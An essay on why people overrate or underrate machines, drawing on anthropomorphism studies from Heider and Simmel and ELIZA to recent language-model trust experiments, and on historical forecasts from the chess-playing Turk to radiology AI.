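Relying on a machine may reduce a person's own accuracy, which calculations about when to defer treat as fixed. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised this worry about factory operators in the 1980s. Medical Economics reports that the pattern has since appeared among endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, after exposure to AI-assisted colonoscopy. To show that AI caused such a decline, researchers must compare the doctors' unaided work before and after they used it and rule out other changes, such as a different mix of patients.

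Suppose a doctor who is right 80% of the time works with a machine that is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When only one of them is right, there is a 69% chance that it is the machine. If the doctor's accuracy then slips to 70%, that chance rises to 79%, so the doctor has more reason to defer to the machine. The doctor also becomes less useful as a check, because the share of cases that both get wrong rises from 2% to 3%.

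A doctor who wrongly believed that the machine was better could make the belief true by deferring to it and losing skill. A doctor who lost skill without noticing would instead trust their own judgement too much, because it would no longer be as good as they remembered.

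## Does seeing machines as human raise estimates of their ability?

People often explain excessive trust in machines by saying that machines seem human. For example, a chatbot writes fluent English and apologises for its mistakes, so its users credit it with understanding and expect too much of it. This explanation holds only if people attribute minds to machines and expect better performance as a result. The second condition doesn't follow from the first, because having a mind doesn't guarantee being good at a task, and many people are bad at trivia.

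### Shapes with personalities

People can see even simple moving shapes as alive. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed one group of 34 undergraduate women a film and asked them to write down what had happened. In the film, which lasted about two and a half minutes, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. Only one woman described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she once called the large triangle "he". The rest described living things, mostly people, and 19 told a connected story, such as one about two men fighting over a woman.

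Heider and Simmel told another 36 women to treat the shapes as people and asked what kind of person each one was. All but one used words such as "aggressive" or "bully" for the large triangle. Thirteen described the small triangle as clever, crafty or something similar, while three described the large one as stupid or easily confused, probably because the other two shapes had locked it in. The women saw all the shapes as people but thought some were smarter than others.

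The experiment doesn't show that anyone believed triangles have minds. Heider and Simmel used words such as "fight" and "chase" in their own summary of the film because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow.

In *On seeing human* (2007), the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that three factors determine when people see human traits in other things. The first is how easily their knowledge of people comes to mind and how well it seems to fit, so a robot with a face should seem more human than a filing cabinet. The second is the wish to understand and predict what something will do, which should make an erratic machine seem more human than a reliable one. The third is the wish for company, so lonely people should see human traits in things more often than people with many friends.

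Designers can influence the first factor. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* lists a human-like shape, voice and gestures among the features that lead people to see robots as human.

The second factor poses a problem for the view that seeing machines as human makes people overrate them. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making sense by making sentient*, found that unpredictability makes people more likely to attribute minds to things. In one of their studies, people whose computers often went wrong were more likely to say that the computers seemed to have minds of their own. Someone who accuses a computer of losing a file on purpose is treating it as a person without thinking highly of its work.

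People who talk about machines as if they were human may also think about them that way. Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me* describes an experiment in which thinking about objects activated the same parts of the brain as thinking about other people's mental states. But this brain activity doesn't show how well people expect the objects to perform.

### How ELIZA worked

The best-known story about people who saw a mind in a computer concerns ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychotherapist. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, compared the program to a foreigner who recognises only a few words of English but wants to seem sympathetic. Suppose someone says, "It seems that you hate me." The foreigner catches only "you" and "me", and splits the sentence around them:

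| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pattern** | any words | you | any words | me |
| **Sentence** | It seems that | you | hate | me |

A second rule builds the reply by discarding part 1, writing "What makes you think I", and then adding part 3 and the word "you". The result is "What makes you think I hate you". The rule would work just as well with "admire" or a made-up word in place of "hate".

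ELIZA searched each sentence for keywords to decide which patterns to try, and some keywords ranked above others. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" ranked above "I" because people who say "everybody" usually have someone particular in mind, and the program could ask who that was. The longest list Weizenbaum had tried contained about 50 keywords.

If a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA printed an empty remark or returned to something the user had typed earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user mentions early on that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later she types only "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. Weizenbaum (1967) pointed out in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that this seemingly perceptive reply was the only one in the conversation that drew on anything except the user's previous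 line. Readers who found the rest coherent had supplied the connections themselves.

Having the program play a psychotherapist helped hide how little it could do. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist says, "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking, not that he knows nothing about boats.

### What ELIZA's users believed

Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that some users had been very hard to convince that his program ELIZA was not human. The following year he described how his secretary, who had watched him work on the program and knew it was a machine, asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. He thought this showed how well the program maintained an illusion of understanding.

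The secretary's wish for privacy is weak evidence that she rated the program's ability highly. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, and they don't think the diary understands them. No one asked her how clever she thought the program was.

The story also changed over the years. In 1967 Weizenbaum wrote that his secretary had asked for permission to use the program, but in a recording that 99% Invisible broadcast, he said that he had asked her to his office and sat her down at the keyboard. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* discusses whether she was a composite of several users, or even fictional. His archive also contains several versions of the famous sample conversation, along with hand-edited records.

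The instructions users received also matter. Weizenbaum told new users to imagine they had the kind of problem they might take to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were talking to one, and never to abandon the role. A user who followed these instructions would have typed as if ELIZA understood, whatever they believed. If users stepped out of the role, the replies quickly got worse.

Writers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for a general tendency to see more understanding, empathy or intelligence in a program than its workings justify. This tendency may well exist, but the original episode hardly establishes it, because Weizenbaum reported no figures for how many people were fooled or for how long. He had hoped to use ELIZA to study how people interpret what computers tell them, but he did not pursue this, which *How ELIZA’s Success Revealed the Pitfalls of Machine Credibility* describes as regrettable.

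The sense of talking to someone soon disappears with ELIZA but lasts with a language model, as the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) reply in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that a more convincing conversation doesn't prove that users are right to see a mind, and could simply strengthen the ELIZA effect. That is true, but a program that can answer follow-up questions about a contract for an hour has abilities that ELIZA lacked. Users who expect more of it are at least partly responding to those abilities.

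### Manners towards computers

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, communication researchers at Stanford University, collected evidence that people apply social rules to computers without noticing. They described it in *The Media Equation* (1996). In one kind of experiment, participants worked with a computer and then rated its performance. Those who gave their ratings on the same computer rated it more favorably than those who used another computer or paper, as if to spare its feelings. Participants generally denied that they would do this.

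The experiment suggests that ratings may not reflect people's real opinions of machines. If people are polite to the machine they are rating, they will rate it higher than they really think it deserves, and a researcher could mistake their politeness for overrating.

That danger may have passed, at least for ordinary computers. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023; "CASA" stands for "computers are social actors"), Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment and found no sign that people still treated a desktop computer as a social being. Heyselaar suggested that people may do so only while a technology is new. If so, people should become less polite to chatbots as they get used to them. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2026), Pauketat, Shank and colleagues also mention this possibility, but they cite other research suggesting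 that social responses develop with repeated use.

In another experiment, reported in *Are Machines Gender Neutral?* (1997), Nass, Moon and Green gave computers recorded male or female voices. People rated the female-voiced computer as a better source of information about love and relationships, and the male-voiced one as a better source about computers. The voice made the machine seem more capable on one subject and less capable on another, depending on people's expectations of men and women.

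### A car called Iris

In *The mind in the machine* (2014), Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley tested whether human features make people trust a machine's skill. They put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, a second had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and a third had the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded female voice. The voice followed much the same script that an experimenter read to the second group, so both groups heard similar information about what the car was doing.

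People trusted Iris to drive competently more than they trusted the nameless self-driving car. They said so in questionnaires, and their behaviour and heart rates were consistent with their answers. Everyone in the self-driving groups later had an accident that another driver clearly caused, and those with Iris blamed their car less.

This experiment is some of the best evidence that a human-like manner raises estimates of ability, because the two self-driving cars drove identically. At least one group's average level of trust must therefore have been wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which. The people with the nameless car may have been too nervous, and Iris's human-like manner may have brought the others closer to the right level of trust.

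The voice may also have given people a reason to trust the car. When a car announces a turn before making it, the driver learns that the car has detected the turn. The second group heard about the same event from a person, which showed only that the person knew about it.

Michelle Cohn and colleagues found a similar effect with chatbots in *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024). They showed 2,165 Americans answers that supposedly came from a language model. People who could hear the answers as well as read them thought the system was more human-like and rated its information as more accurate, although the content was the same. Accuracy ratings also rose when the model referred to itself as "I" instead of "the system", but only for one of the topics.

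### Conscious or clever?

Psychologists often divide the minds that people attribute to others into agency, which includes planning, self-control and communication, and experience, which includes pain, pleasure and hunger. Freire and colleagues point out that someone can credit a machine with competence without thinking it feels anything. If the two beliefs are separate, a person who thinks a chatbot is conscious won't necessarily overrate its answers.

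Many people think that chatbots might have experiences. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024), Colombatto and Fleming asked 300 Americans to rate how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences, from 1 to 100. Two-thirds gave a rating above 1, and people who used ChatGPT more often tended to give higher ratings. The two-thirds includes anyone who answered 2 because they didn't want to rule the idea out.

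Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming then tested whether such beliefs are linked to trust. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), 410 people rated a language model's mental capacities, then answered questions and could change their answers after seeing the model's advice. People who thought the model was more conscious were no more likely to take its advice, and those who credited it with more experience, such as emotions, took its advice slightly less. People who thought it was more intelligent took its advice more.

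This counts heavily against the idea that people defer to chatbots because they see them as conscious. A friendly manner could still make a chatbot seem more intelligent, and so lead people to trust it. The study also measured only beliefs people already held, and people who enjoy thinking of a chatbot as a companion may differ in many ways from people who want it to do their accounts.

Pauketat and colleagues changed people's beliefs about an AI instead of just measuring them. In four experiments with 2,702 people, they described an AI as autonomous, as sentient (able to sense and feel), as both or as neither. Calling it sentient made people attribute more of a mind to it than calling it autonomous did, on a measure that included thinking as well as emotion. Calling it sentient also made it seem more autonomous, and this effect was larger than the effect of calling it autonomous on how sentient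 it seemed.

So people who hear that an AI can feel also conclude that it can think, which seems to contradict the finding about advice. The difference may come from how much people knew. Pauketat's participants had only a description, and a machine that really had feelings would be remarkably advanced, so they could sensibly suppose that it had other abilities too. Participants who rated a real language model could draw on what they already knew about its answers.

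### Changing the manner of a chatbot

*Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (Karami, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) sorts habits that could make ChatGPT's replies seem human into 17 kinds, including apologies, claims to understand and expressions of enthusiasm. Some of its examples are a stretch. It lists a reply beginning "I see" under references to having a body, and a remark that the best programming language to learn "depends" under simulated inner experience. The second reply also shows that a human-like answer can be a good one. Removing every sign of reasoning from a chatbot's answers may therefore make it both less human-like and less useful. If users then trust it less, researchers won't know which change was the cause.

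In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen kept the model the same and changed its manner. Participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a program, then decided which was the person. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when the researchers had instructed it to act like a particular sort of young person, but only 36% of the time without those instructions. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4o, also without the instructions, 21% of the time, and ELIZA, a program then almost 60 years old, 23% of the time.

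GPT-4o could write computer programs and pass professional exams, whereas ELIZA could rearrange sentences. Participants weren't judging ability, so they didn't misjudge it, but the result shows that how human a machine seems can have little to do with what it can do. Extra skill can even reveal that it is a machine, as Turing expected fast arithmetic would.

The effect of a human-like manner on trust also varies by country. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement and Trust Globally* (2025), by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, reports two experiments in which 3,500 people from ten countries talked freely with a chatbot. More human-like designs made the chatbot seem more human, but some design choices that increased trust in Brazil could reduce it in Japan. If seeing a machine as human automatically made people overrate it, trust should have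 risen in both countries.

### Too strange to be clever

People can underrate a machine that seems inhuman. Parents thought much less of the chatbot Dewey after it made mistakes that no person would make, even though most of its answers were useful.

In Weizenbaum's account of such a change of opinion, a user starts with generous assumptions about the other party in a conversation and interprets odd replies to fit them. At first a strange reply can improve the impression, because the user invents a subtle reason for it. When these reasons become too elaborate or contradict each other, the user decides that the other party is not so smart after all. This could explain why people go straight from expecting too much of a machine to expecting too little.

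Learning how a program works can have the same effect. Once someone has seen the rules, Weizenbaum wrote, they think "I could have written that" and move the program from the shelf for intelligent things to the one for curios. He wanted his readers to dismiss ELIZA's therapist in this way, and they were right to. But dismissing everything called ELIZA would have been premature, because by 1967 he had replaced the program with a version that could also calculate. A user could tell it that a ball had a radius of 10 and ask for its area, and the program would check whether the ball was a sphere before answering. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) argue that ELIZA was a sophisticated platform and that most accounts of it overlook this.

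People are especially reluctant to credit machines with skills that seem to need feelings. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak found that messages from an AI made people feel more heard than messages from other people did, and that the AI was better at detecting their emotions. When recipients learned that a message came from an AI, they felt less heard. Perhaps they wanted the message to come from someone who cared about them. But anyone who concluded that the AI had misread their emotions would have underrated it.

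In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found that people trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective. People became more willing to use algorithms for these tasks when the researchers presented the algorithms as having more human-like emotional abilities. Whether this made people overrate the algorithms or stop underrating them depends on how good the algorithms were.

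### How much of the overrating it explains

In several of the clearest cases of high expectations, people expected the machine to do better than a person. In the trivia experiment, for example, people who saw no scores rated the AI well above other people. If they overrated it because they thought of it as a person, they should have expected it to do about as well as other people.

The same is true of help with small tasks, where people expected a chatbot to save them much more time than a human helper. They would have been almost right if they had treated the chatbot as a person who needed the job explained. Algorithm appreciation fits this pattern too. In all three cases, people's expectations seem to have come from their idea of what computers are good at.

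The experiments with Iris and with spoken answers suggest that human features still have some effect. Human features also made people more likely to give an AI every maths problem, though that mistake did them little harm. Effects of this size could explain a small part of the overrating that researchers have measured, but none of these experiments compared people's expectations with the machine's actual score for both a human-like machine and a plain one.

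Seeing a machine as human probably misleads people most about abilities that almost every adult has but the machine lacks. Someone who talks to a fluent chatbot may assume it will remember tomorrow what they told it today, because a person would. On tasks that machines do better than people, seeing a machine as human makes people underestimate it.

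## What past machines show about overrating and underrating

Old forecasts about machines can be checked against what happened, but they are hard to score because one forecast often combines several predictions. Someone who says that machines will replace radiologists within five years expects machines to read scans well enough, cost little enough, and be allowed to work alone in hospitals, all before the deadline. The forecast can fail on any of these points, but only a failure on the first shows that the person overrated what the machines could do.

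### How calculation became mechanical

In 1791 the French engineer Gaspard de Prony began a project to calculate about 200,000 logarithms to at least fourteen decimal places. He had no machines, so he divided the work into small steps, a method he took from Adam Smith's description of a pin factory. According to *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* (Daston, 2017), a few distinguished mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight others turned them into simple sums, and 70 or 80 people who knew only elementary arithmetic did the adding and subtracting. Prony noticed that the workers he thought least intelligent produced the sheets with the fewest errors. Babbage concluded that if people could do this work without thinking, a machine could do it too.

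Daston argues that calculation sank from an intellectual activity to a mechanical one between about 1800 and 1970. Early in that period, people told stories about Carl Friedrich Gauss's childhood sums as signs of his genius. By the end of the nineteenth century, people who could calculate very fast performed in vaudeville.

This resembles the AI effect, except that the work lost standing when Prony divided it into small steps, long before a machine took it over. He called the work "purely mechanical" when his workers had nothing more advanced than quill pens, and reliable calculating machines did not spread until the 1870s. According to Daston, those machines made human calculators look mechanical without seeming intelligent themselves.

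People may once have overrated calculation. In the 1890s the psychologist Alfred Binet tested a calculating prodigy against four cashiers from a Paris department store. The best cashier beat him at multiplying small numbers, but he beat all four on longer ones. Binet concluded that such prodigies' real gifts were memory and attention. If he was right, people had good reason to stop treating fast arithmetic as a sign of general brilliance.

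But calling the work mechanical also hid how hard it still was. In 1931 psychologists studied women who operated calculating machines for a French railway. Each calculation took 16 steps, and the operator had to keep checking names, figures and the machine. The psychologists thought nobody could do this for long without rest.

At Britain's Nautical Almanac, which published astronomical tables for sailors, machines could do the sums from the start, but the hard part was reorganising the office around them. In 1928 its head wanted to lease a punched-card machine to calculate the Moon's position. He put the cost at £607, compared with £500 a year for the old method, and his staff would have to punch twelve million figures onto cards. For another lunar table, one man had done the work in four or five months, with no instructions beyond being told to do it. With machines, six or seven people shared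 the work and needed more than 100 sets of instructions. The office fell a year behind, but the new methods eventually cost at least 20% less than the old ones.

In a passage that the AA School quotes, the historian Simon Schaffer argues that Babbage's engines could look intelligent only if the workers who built and ran them went unnoticed. He sees this as a motive for overlooking their work.

### A machine with a man inside

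The chess-playing Turk, which Wolfgang von Kempelen built around 1770 for the Austrian court, was a life-sized figure in a turban, seated at a cabinet full of clockwork. A strong chess player hidden inside the cabinet chose its moves. Its later owner, Johann Maelzel, took it to America. In his 1836 essay *Maelzel's Chess-Player*, Poe complained that men of "mechanical genius" everywhere declared it a pure machine. But Smithsonian magazine's *Debunking the Mechanical Turk Helped Set Edgar Allan Poe on the Path* says that most people thought it was a fake and only wondered how it worked, so the Turk is weak evidence that the public overrated machines.

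Poe set out to prove that a person controlled the Turk, Maelzel's chess-playing machine. Some of his arguments in the Southern Literary Messenger were good. He noticed that the figure's shoulder stirred about two seconds before its arm moved. If the opponent took back a move in between, the arm stayed still, even when Maelzel had his back turned, so somebody else must have been watching the board. Poe also noticed that the Turk shook its head and rolled its eyes only when its next move was obvious. He supposed that the hidden man was too busy to work these parts when he had to think.

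Poe's best-known argument was much worse. The Turk sometimes lost, and he thought that a pure machine "would always win". He reasoned that once an inventor had found the principle by which a machine could play chess, extending it would let the machine win one game, and extending it further would let it win every game. The Library of America (2018) calls this overconfidence in machines that run on logic.

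Poe wrongly thought that playing chess perfectly was only slightly harder than playing it at all. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that a computer checking one possible game every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose a perfect first move. Practical chess programs look only a limited number of moves ahead and estimate which side is doing better, so they can lose. Deep Blue lost one of its six games against Kasparov in 1997, though it won the match.

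Poe also underrated machines in the same essay. He accepted that Babbage's engine could calculate, because each step in a calculation follows from the one before. In chess, a move doesn't determine the opponent's reply, so Poe thought no machine could play the game. Because he assumed that machines follow a fixed course without error, he overestimated how well a chess machine would play and underestimated the chance that anyone could build one. He was still right that a person operated the Turk.

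Hidden workers still make machines look more capable than they are. Amazon's Just Walk Out system let shoppers take goods and leave, and used cameras and sensors to work out the bill. Unlike the Turk, it did at least part of the job itself, but in 2024 The Information reported that about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022 had needed human review, and that more than 1,000 people in India worked on the system. Amazon disputed this, saying that the workers mostly labelled video to improve the system and checked only a small minority of visits.

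### Thinking machines on schedule

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort images. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison* describes it as a room-sized grid of 400 light sensors. The New York Times reported that the US Navy, which paid for the research, expected such a machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

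Rosenblatt (1961) later blamed the press, which he compared to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and cited a headline about a Frankenstein monster. But his own announcement was hardly cautious, introducing a machine that "senses, recognizes, remembers, and responds like the human mind" (Rosenblatt, 1958).

A small example shows how far this was from the truth. The simplest perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and answers "yes" if the total is greater than a threshold, *t*. When it gets an example wrong, it adjusts the weights. Suppose that it has two sensors and should answer "yes" only when exactly one of them is lit:

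1. With neither lit, the total is 0. The answer should be "no", so *t* must be at least 0.
2. With either one lit, the answer should be "yes", so each weight must be greater than *t*.
3. With both lit, the total is then greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*. The perceptron answers "yes", which is wrong.

Training cannot fix this. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved more general limits in 1969, and funding for such research collapsed. Yet networks with several layers can solve the problem, and today's AI developed from them. The same newspaper report predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people and translate speech instantly, and today's networks do both. The reporters greatly overrated the 1958 machine, but some of their predictions about its successors were wrong mainly about the date.

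In a 1957 lecture, later published with his colleague Allen Newell, Herbert Simon also predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics admired. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* records that one player who had read about the chess program behind this forecast laughed because they knew too much about the game to believe it. The player was right, since Deep Blue's victory came 30 years after Simon's deadline. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes Simon as saying in the same lecture that machines would "in a visible future" handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind has.

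Herbert Simon's most famous forecast, from 1960, was that machines would be able within twenty years to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their original sources, found that writers usually leave out the rest of the forecast. Simon expected people to keep many jobs, including rough manual work and face-to-face services, because machines would have less of an advantage there. He was too optimistic about what machines would be able to do, but he did not predict that they would replace all office and factory workers by 1980.

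Disappointment with such forecasts helped produce the opposite error. Britain's Science Research Council asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill to survey the field. In *Artificial Intelligence*, published in 1973, Lighthill (1972) found that much of the field had failed to deliver. General methods that worked on toy problems became hopelessly slow on real ones, because the number of possibilities multiplied at each step. Chess programs played no better than amateurs. He expected researchers to abandon work on general-purpose robots within 25 years.

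Lighthill was largely right about the machines he saw. But 25 years later Deep Blue beat the world champion, and researchers were still building robots. Lighthill had described his report as a lay person's view after two months of reading and conversation. Even so, according to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the government used it to justify ending support for AI research at all but two universities.

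### Robots and radiologists

General Motors spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants and equipment in the 1980s, much of it on automation. Its Hamtramck factory in Detroit opened in 1985 with about 260 robots. The analyst Maryann Keller describes the early months in *Rude Awakening* (1989). Painting robots sprayed each other instead of the cars, and GM had to send cars across town to a 57-year-old factory for repainting. When one large machine stopped, the whole line stopped.

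Meanwhile GM ran a much less automated factory with Toyota in Fremont, California, staffed mostly with workers from a GM plant that had closed there. In *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), Womack, Jones and Roos report that the Fremont factory needed 19 hours of labour per car, compared with 31 at GM's conventional plant in Framingham, Massachusetts. The comparison shows that GM could have gained a great deal by organising people better, a gain its managers seem to have underrated while they were buying machines. It doesn't show that robots slow a factory down, because Framingham didn't rely heavily on robots either.

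Tesla later bought the Fremont factory and repeated part of the experience there. Elon Musk planned a highly automated line for the Model 3 and promised 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017. In April 2018 he wrote that excessive automation had been his mistake and that "Humans are underrated." Tesla reached the promised rate six months late, after tearing out a complex network of conveyor belts and setting up an extra assembly line in a tent.

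Elon Musk gave the example of a Tesla robot that laid fibreglass mats on battery packs. It kept failing because loose fluff is easy for a hand to pick up but hard for a robot. He later said the mats made no noticeable difference to noise, so Tesla dropped them. Tesla had overrated the robot's grip, but it had also automated an unnecessary job. Robots had been welding car bodies successfully for decades, so the episode doesn't show that people generally overrate factory robots.

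In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, a list that runs to August 2026, counts this as a miss, based on a 2025 assessment that radiologists were still in short supply and used AI as an aid. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than when Hinton spoke. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

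Employment is a poor measure of how well the software reads scans. In the MASAI trial of about 106,000 Swedish women, radiologists with AI support did 44% fewer mammogram readings, and the screening found 29% more cancers. But radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, supervise scans and teach. One study that Deena Mousa cites in *Works in Progress* (2025) found they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI cut all interpretation time by 44%, it would free about 16% of their time, and a 19% rise in demand for their work would use up the saving. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists could therefore be bad even if he judged the software correctly.

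### What automation leaves to people

Engineers have long tried to decide which parts of a job to give to machines. In 1951 a group led by the psychologist Paul Fitts drew up a list for a report on air traffic control:

| People do better at | Machines do better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint lights and sounds | Responding quickly and applying force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
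| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The group was careful to compare people with "present-day machines". It judged those machines well, but the left-hand column, which lists human advantages, no longer holds. Computers now store far more than anyone can remember, and they recognise many patterns better than people do. The right-hand column has hardly changed, since machines rarely get worse at something. Anyone who treated the list as permanent would have underrated machines more with each decade. In 1963 Nehemiah Jordan objected to the comparison itself, arguing that people and machines complement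 each other and that engineers should ask how they can work together.

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers often automate a factory because they consider its operators unreliable. But designers make mistakes too, and they leave the operators with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. An operator who used to run the factory now watches it and takes over when something goes wrong.

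Bainbridge explained why this is harder than the old job. Skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has only watched for years may be a beginner again when the alarm sounds. They also know less about what the plant has been doing recently. Even a highly motivated person starts missing things after about half an hour of watching a screen on which almost nothing happens. The most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because they give people the least practice.

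Giving machines the easy cases and people the hard ones can mislead anyone who compares their error rates. Suppose a worker handles 900 easy cases with a 1% error rate and 100 hard ones with a 20% error rate. They make 29 mistakes in 1,000 cases, or 2.9%. Then a machine takes over the easy cases and also gets 1% of them wrong. The worker's error rate rises to 20%, so they seem twenty times as unreliable as the machine, although the two are equally good at the easy cases and the machine hasn't been tested on the hard ones. A manager who looked only at the error rates would underrate the worker and overrate the machine.

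### Machines that outran the sceptics

Other people have confidently expected too little:

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1979: Douglas Hofstadter speculates that no program will beat everyone at chess unless it has general intelligence | In 1997 Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion |
| 1988: Garry Kasparov says there is "no way" a computer will beat a grandmaster before 2000 | Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen later that year |
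| 1997: the astrophysicist Piet Hut says it may take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 |
| 2014: Rémi Coulom, who wrote a leading Go program, guesses that it will take another ten years | It took less than two |
| 2021: forecasters recruited by Jacob Steinhardt expect the best AI to solve 13% of a set of competition maths problems by mid-2022 | It solved 50% |

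Hofstadter's forecast and some of the overoptimistic ones came from the same mistaken belief, that great chess requires general intelligence. Muehlhauser quotes a history of early AI in which researchers thought that whoever understood great chess playing would have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual behavior". The optimists concluded that a good chess program would lead to a thinking machine, while Hofstadter concluded that a machine without general intelligence couldn't play great chess.

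Some sceptics were right. In 1968 the Scottish chess master David Levy bet several AI researchers that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, then lost all four games to Deep Thought in 1989. He was right only because he set a time limit, since a prediction that no computer would ever beat him would have looked right for 21 years and then failed.

Hubert Dreyfus has a worse reputation than he deserves. AI researchers liked to tell how he belittled chess programs in 1965 and lost to one two years later. Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's 1965 report on AI to be poor, but concluded that its criticisms of the methods of the time were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus sometimes wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant a computer programmed in the usual way of the time. Readers who took him literally thought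 he had made a false prediction about all computers, though he was mainly making a sound judgement of the ones he knew.

Some sceptics claimed to have a proof that machines could not equal minds. It relied on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic contains a true statement it cannot prove. In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that a person can see that such a statement is true while a machine can't, so no machine can equal a mind. The librarian Mortimer Taube used the theorem against machine intelligence the same year. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) replies that nobody has ever written down the corresponding statement for a human being, so nobody knows that people could pass this test either. Real programs may also make mistakes, as people do, in which case they are not the consistent systems the theorem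 describes. AI systems have since settled questions that mathematicians had left open for decades, so anyone who took Gödel's theorem to mean that machines could never contribute to deep mathematics was wrong.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguished "grind", which needs only time and money, from insight, which needs a new idea and whose timing nobody can predict. Their mathematical example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They took its age as a hint that a proof was not close. If human-level AI also needs insights, they added, its arrival is even harder to predict, because nobody knows what those insights are.

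### Counting the misses

All these cases are famous, and people remember forecasts that failed spectacularly. Keenable's list contains 29 missed deadlines and no successes, so it can't show how often forecasts fail. Matthews (2026) uses a different selection to argue the opposite, that universities, banks and governments often dismissed rapid change that small groups of enthusiasts had foreseen. Neither selection shows which error is more common, and nor does Mitchell's list of fallacies.

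Famous quotations can also be unreliable. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Muehlhauser found that Minsky denied saying this, and that the article greatly exaggerated what a Stanford robot could do and called Alan Turing "Ronald". *AI prediction case study 1* points out that hindsight also misleads people into believing that past events could not have happened differently and that everyone should have seen them coming.

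The record of failed forecasts of human-level AI is biased toward optimistic ones, because a forecast can't be shown to be too pessimistic until the machine arrives. Suppose that in 1960 five people predicted such a machine for 1970, 1980, 2000, 2040 and 2060. A historian in 1990 would have found two failures, both too optimistic. If the machine then arrived in 2030, three of the five forecasts would have been too optimistic and two too pessimistic. The historian's list would have been accurate, but it could not have shown which error was more common.

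To avoid relying on famous cases, Armstrong and Sotala used a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Of those 95, 34 put it between 16 and 25 years after the prediction was made. They also tested the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, and found little support for it. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

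Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this came from a spreadsheet mistake, and the two researchers agreed. They had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, thinking it showed whether the person was an expert. Some people, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were therefore in both groups. When Armstrong sorted the forecasters again, 54% of researchers working on general AI predicted it would arrive in 10 to 25 years, compared with 27% of other AI researchers. People who choose to work on general AI may know more about it, or they may have chosen it because they were optimistic.

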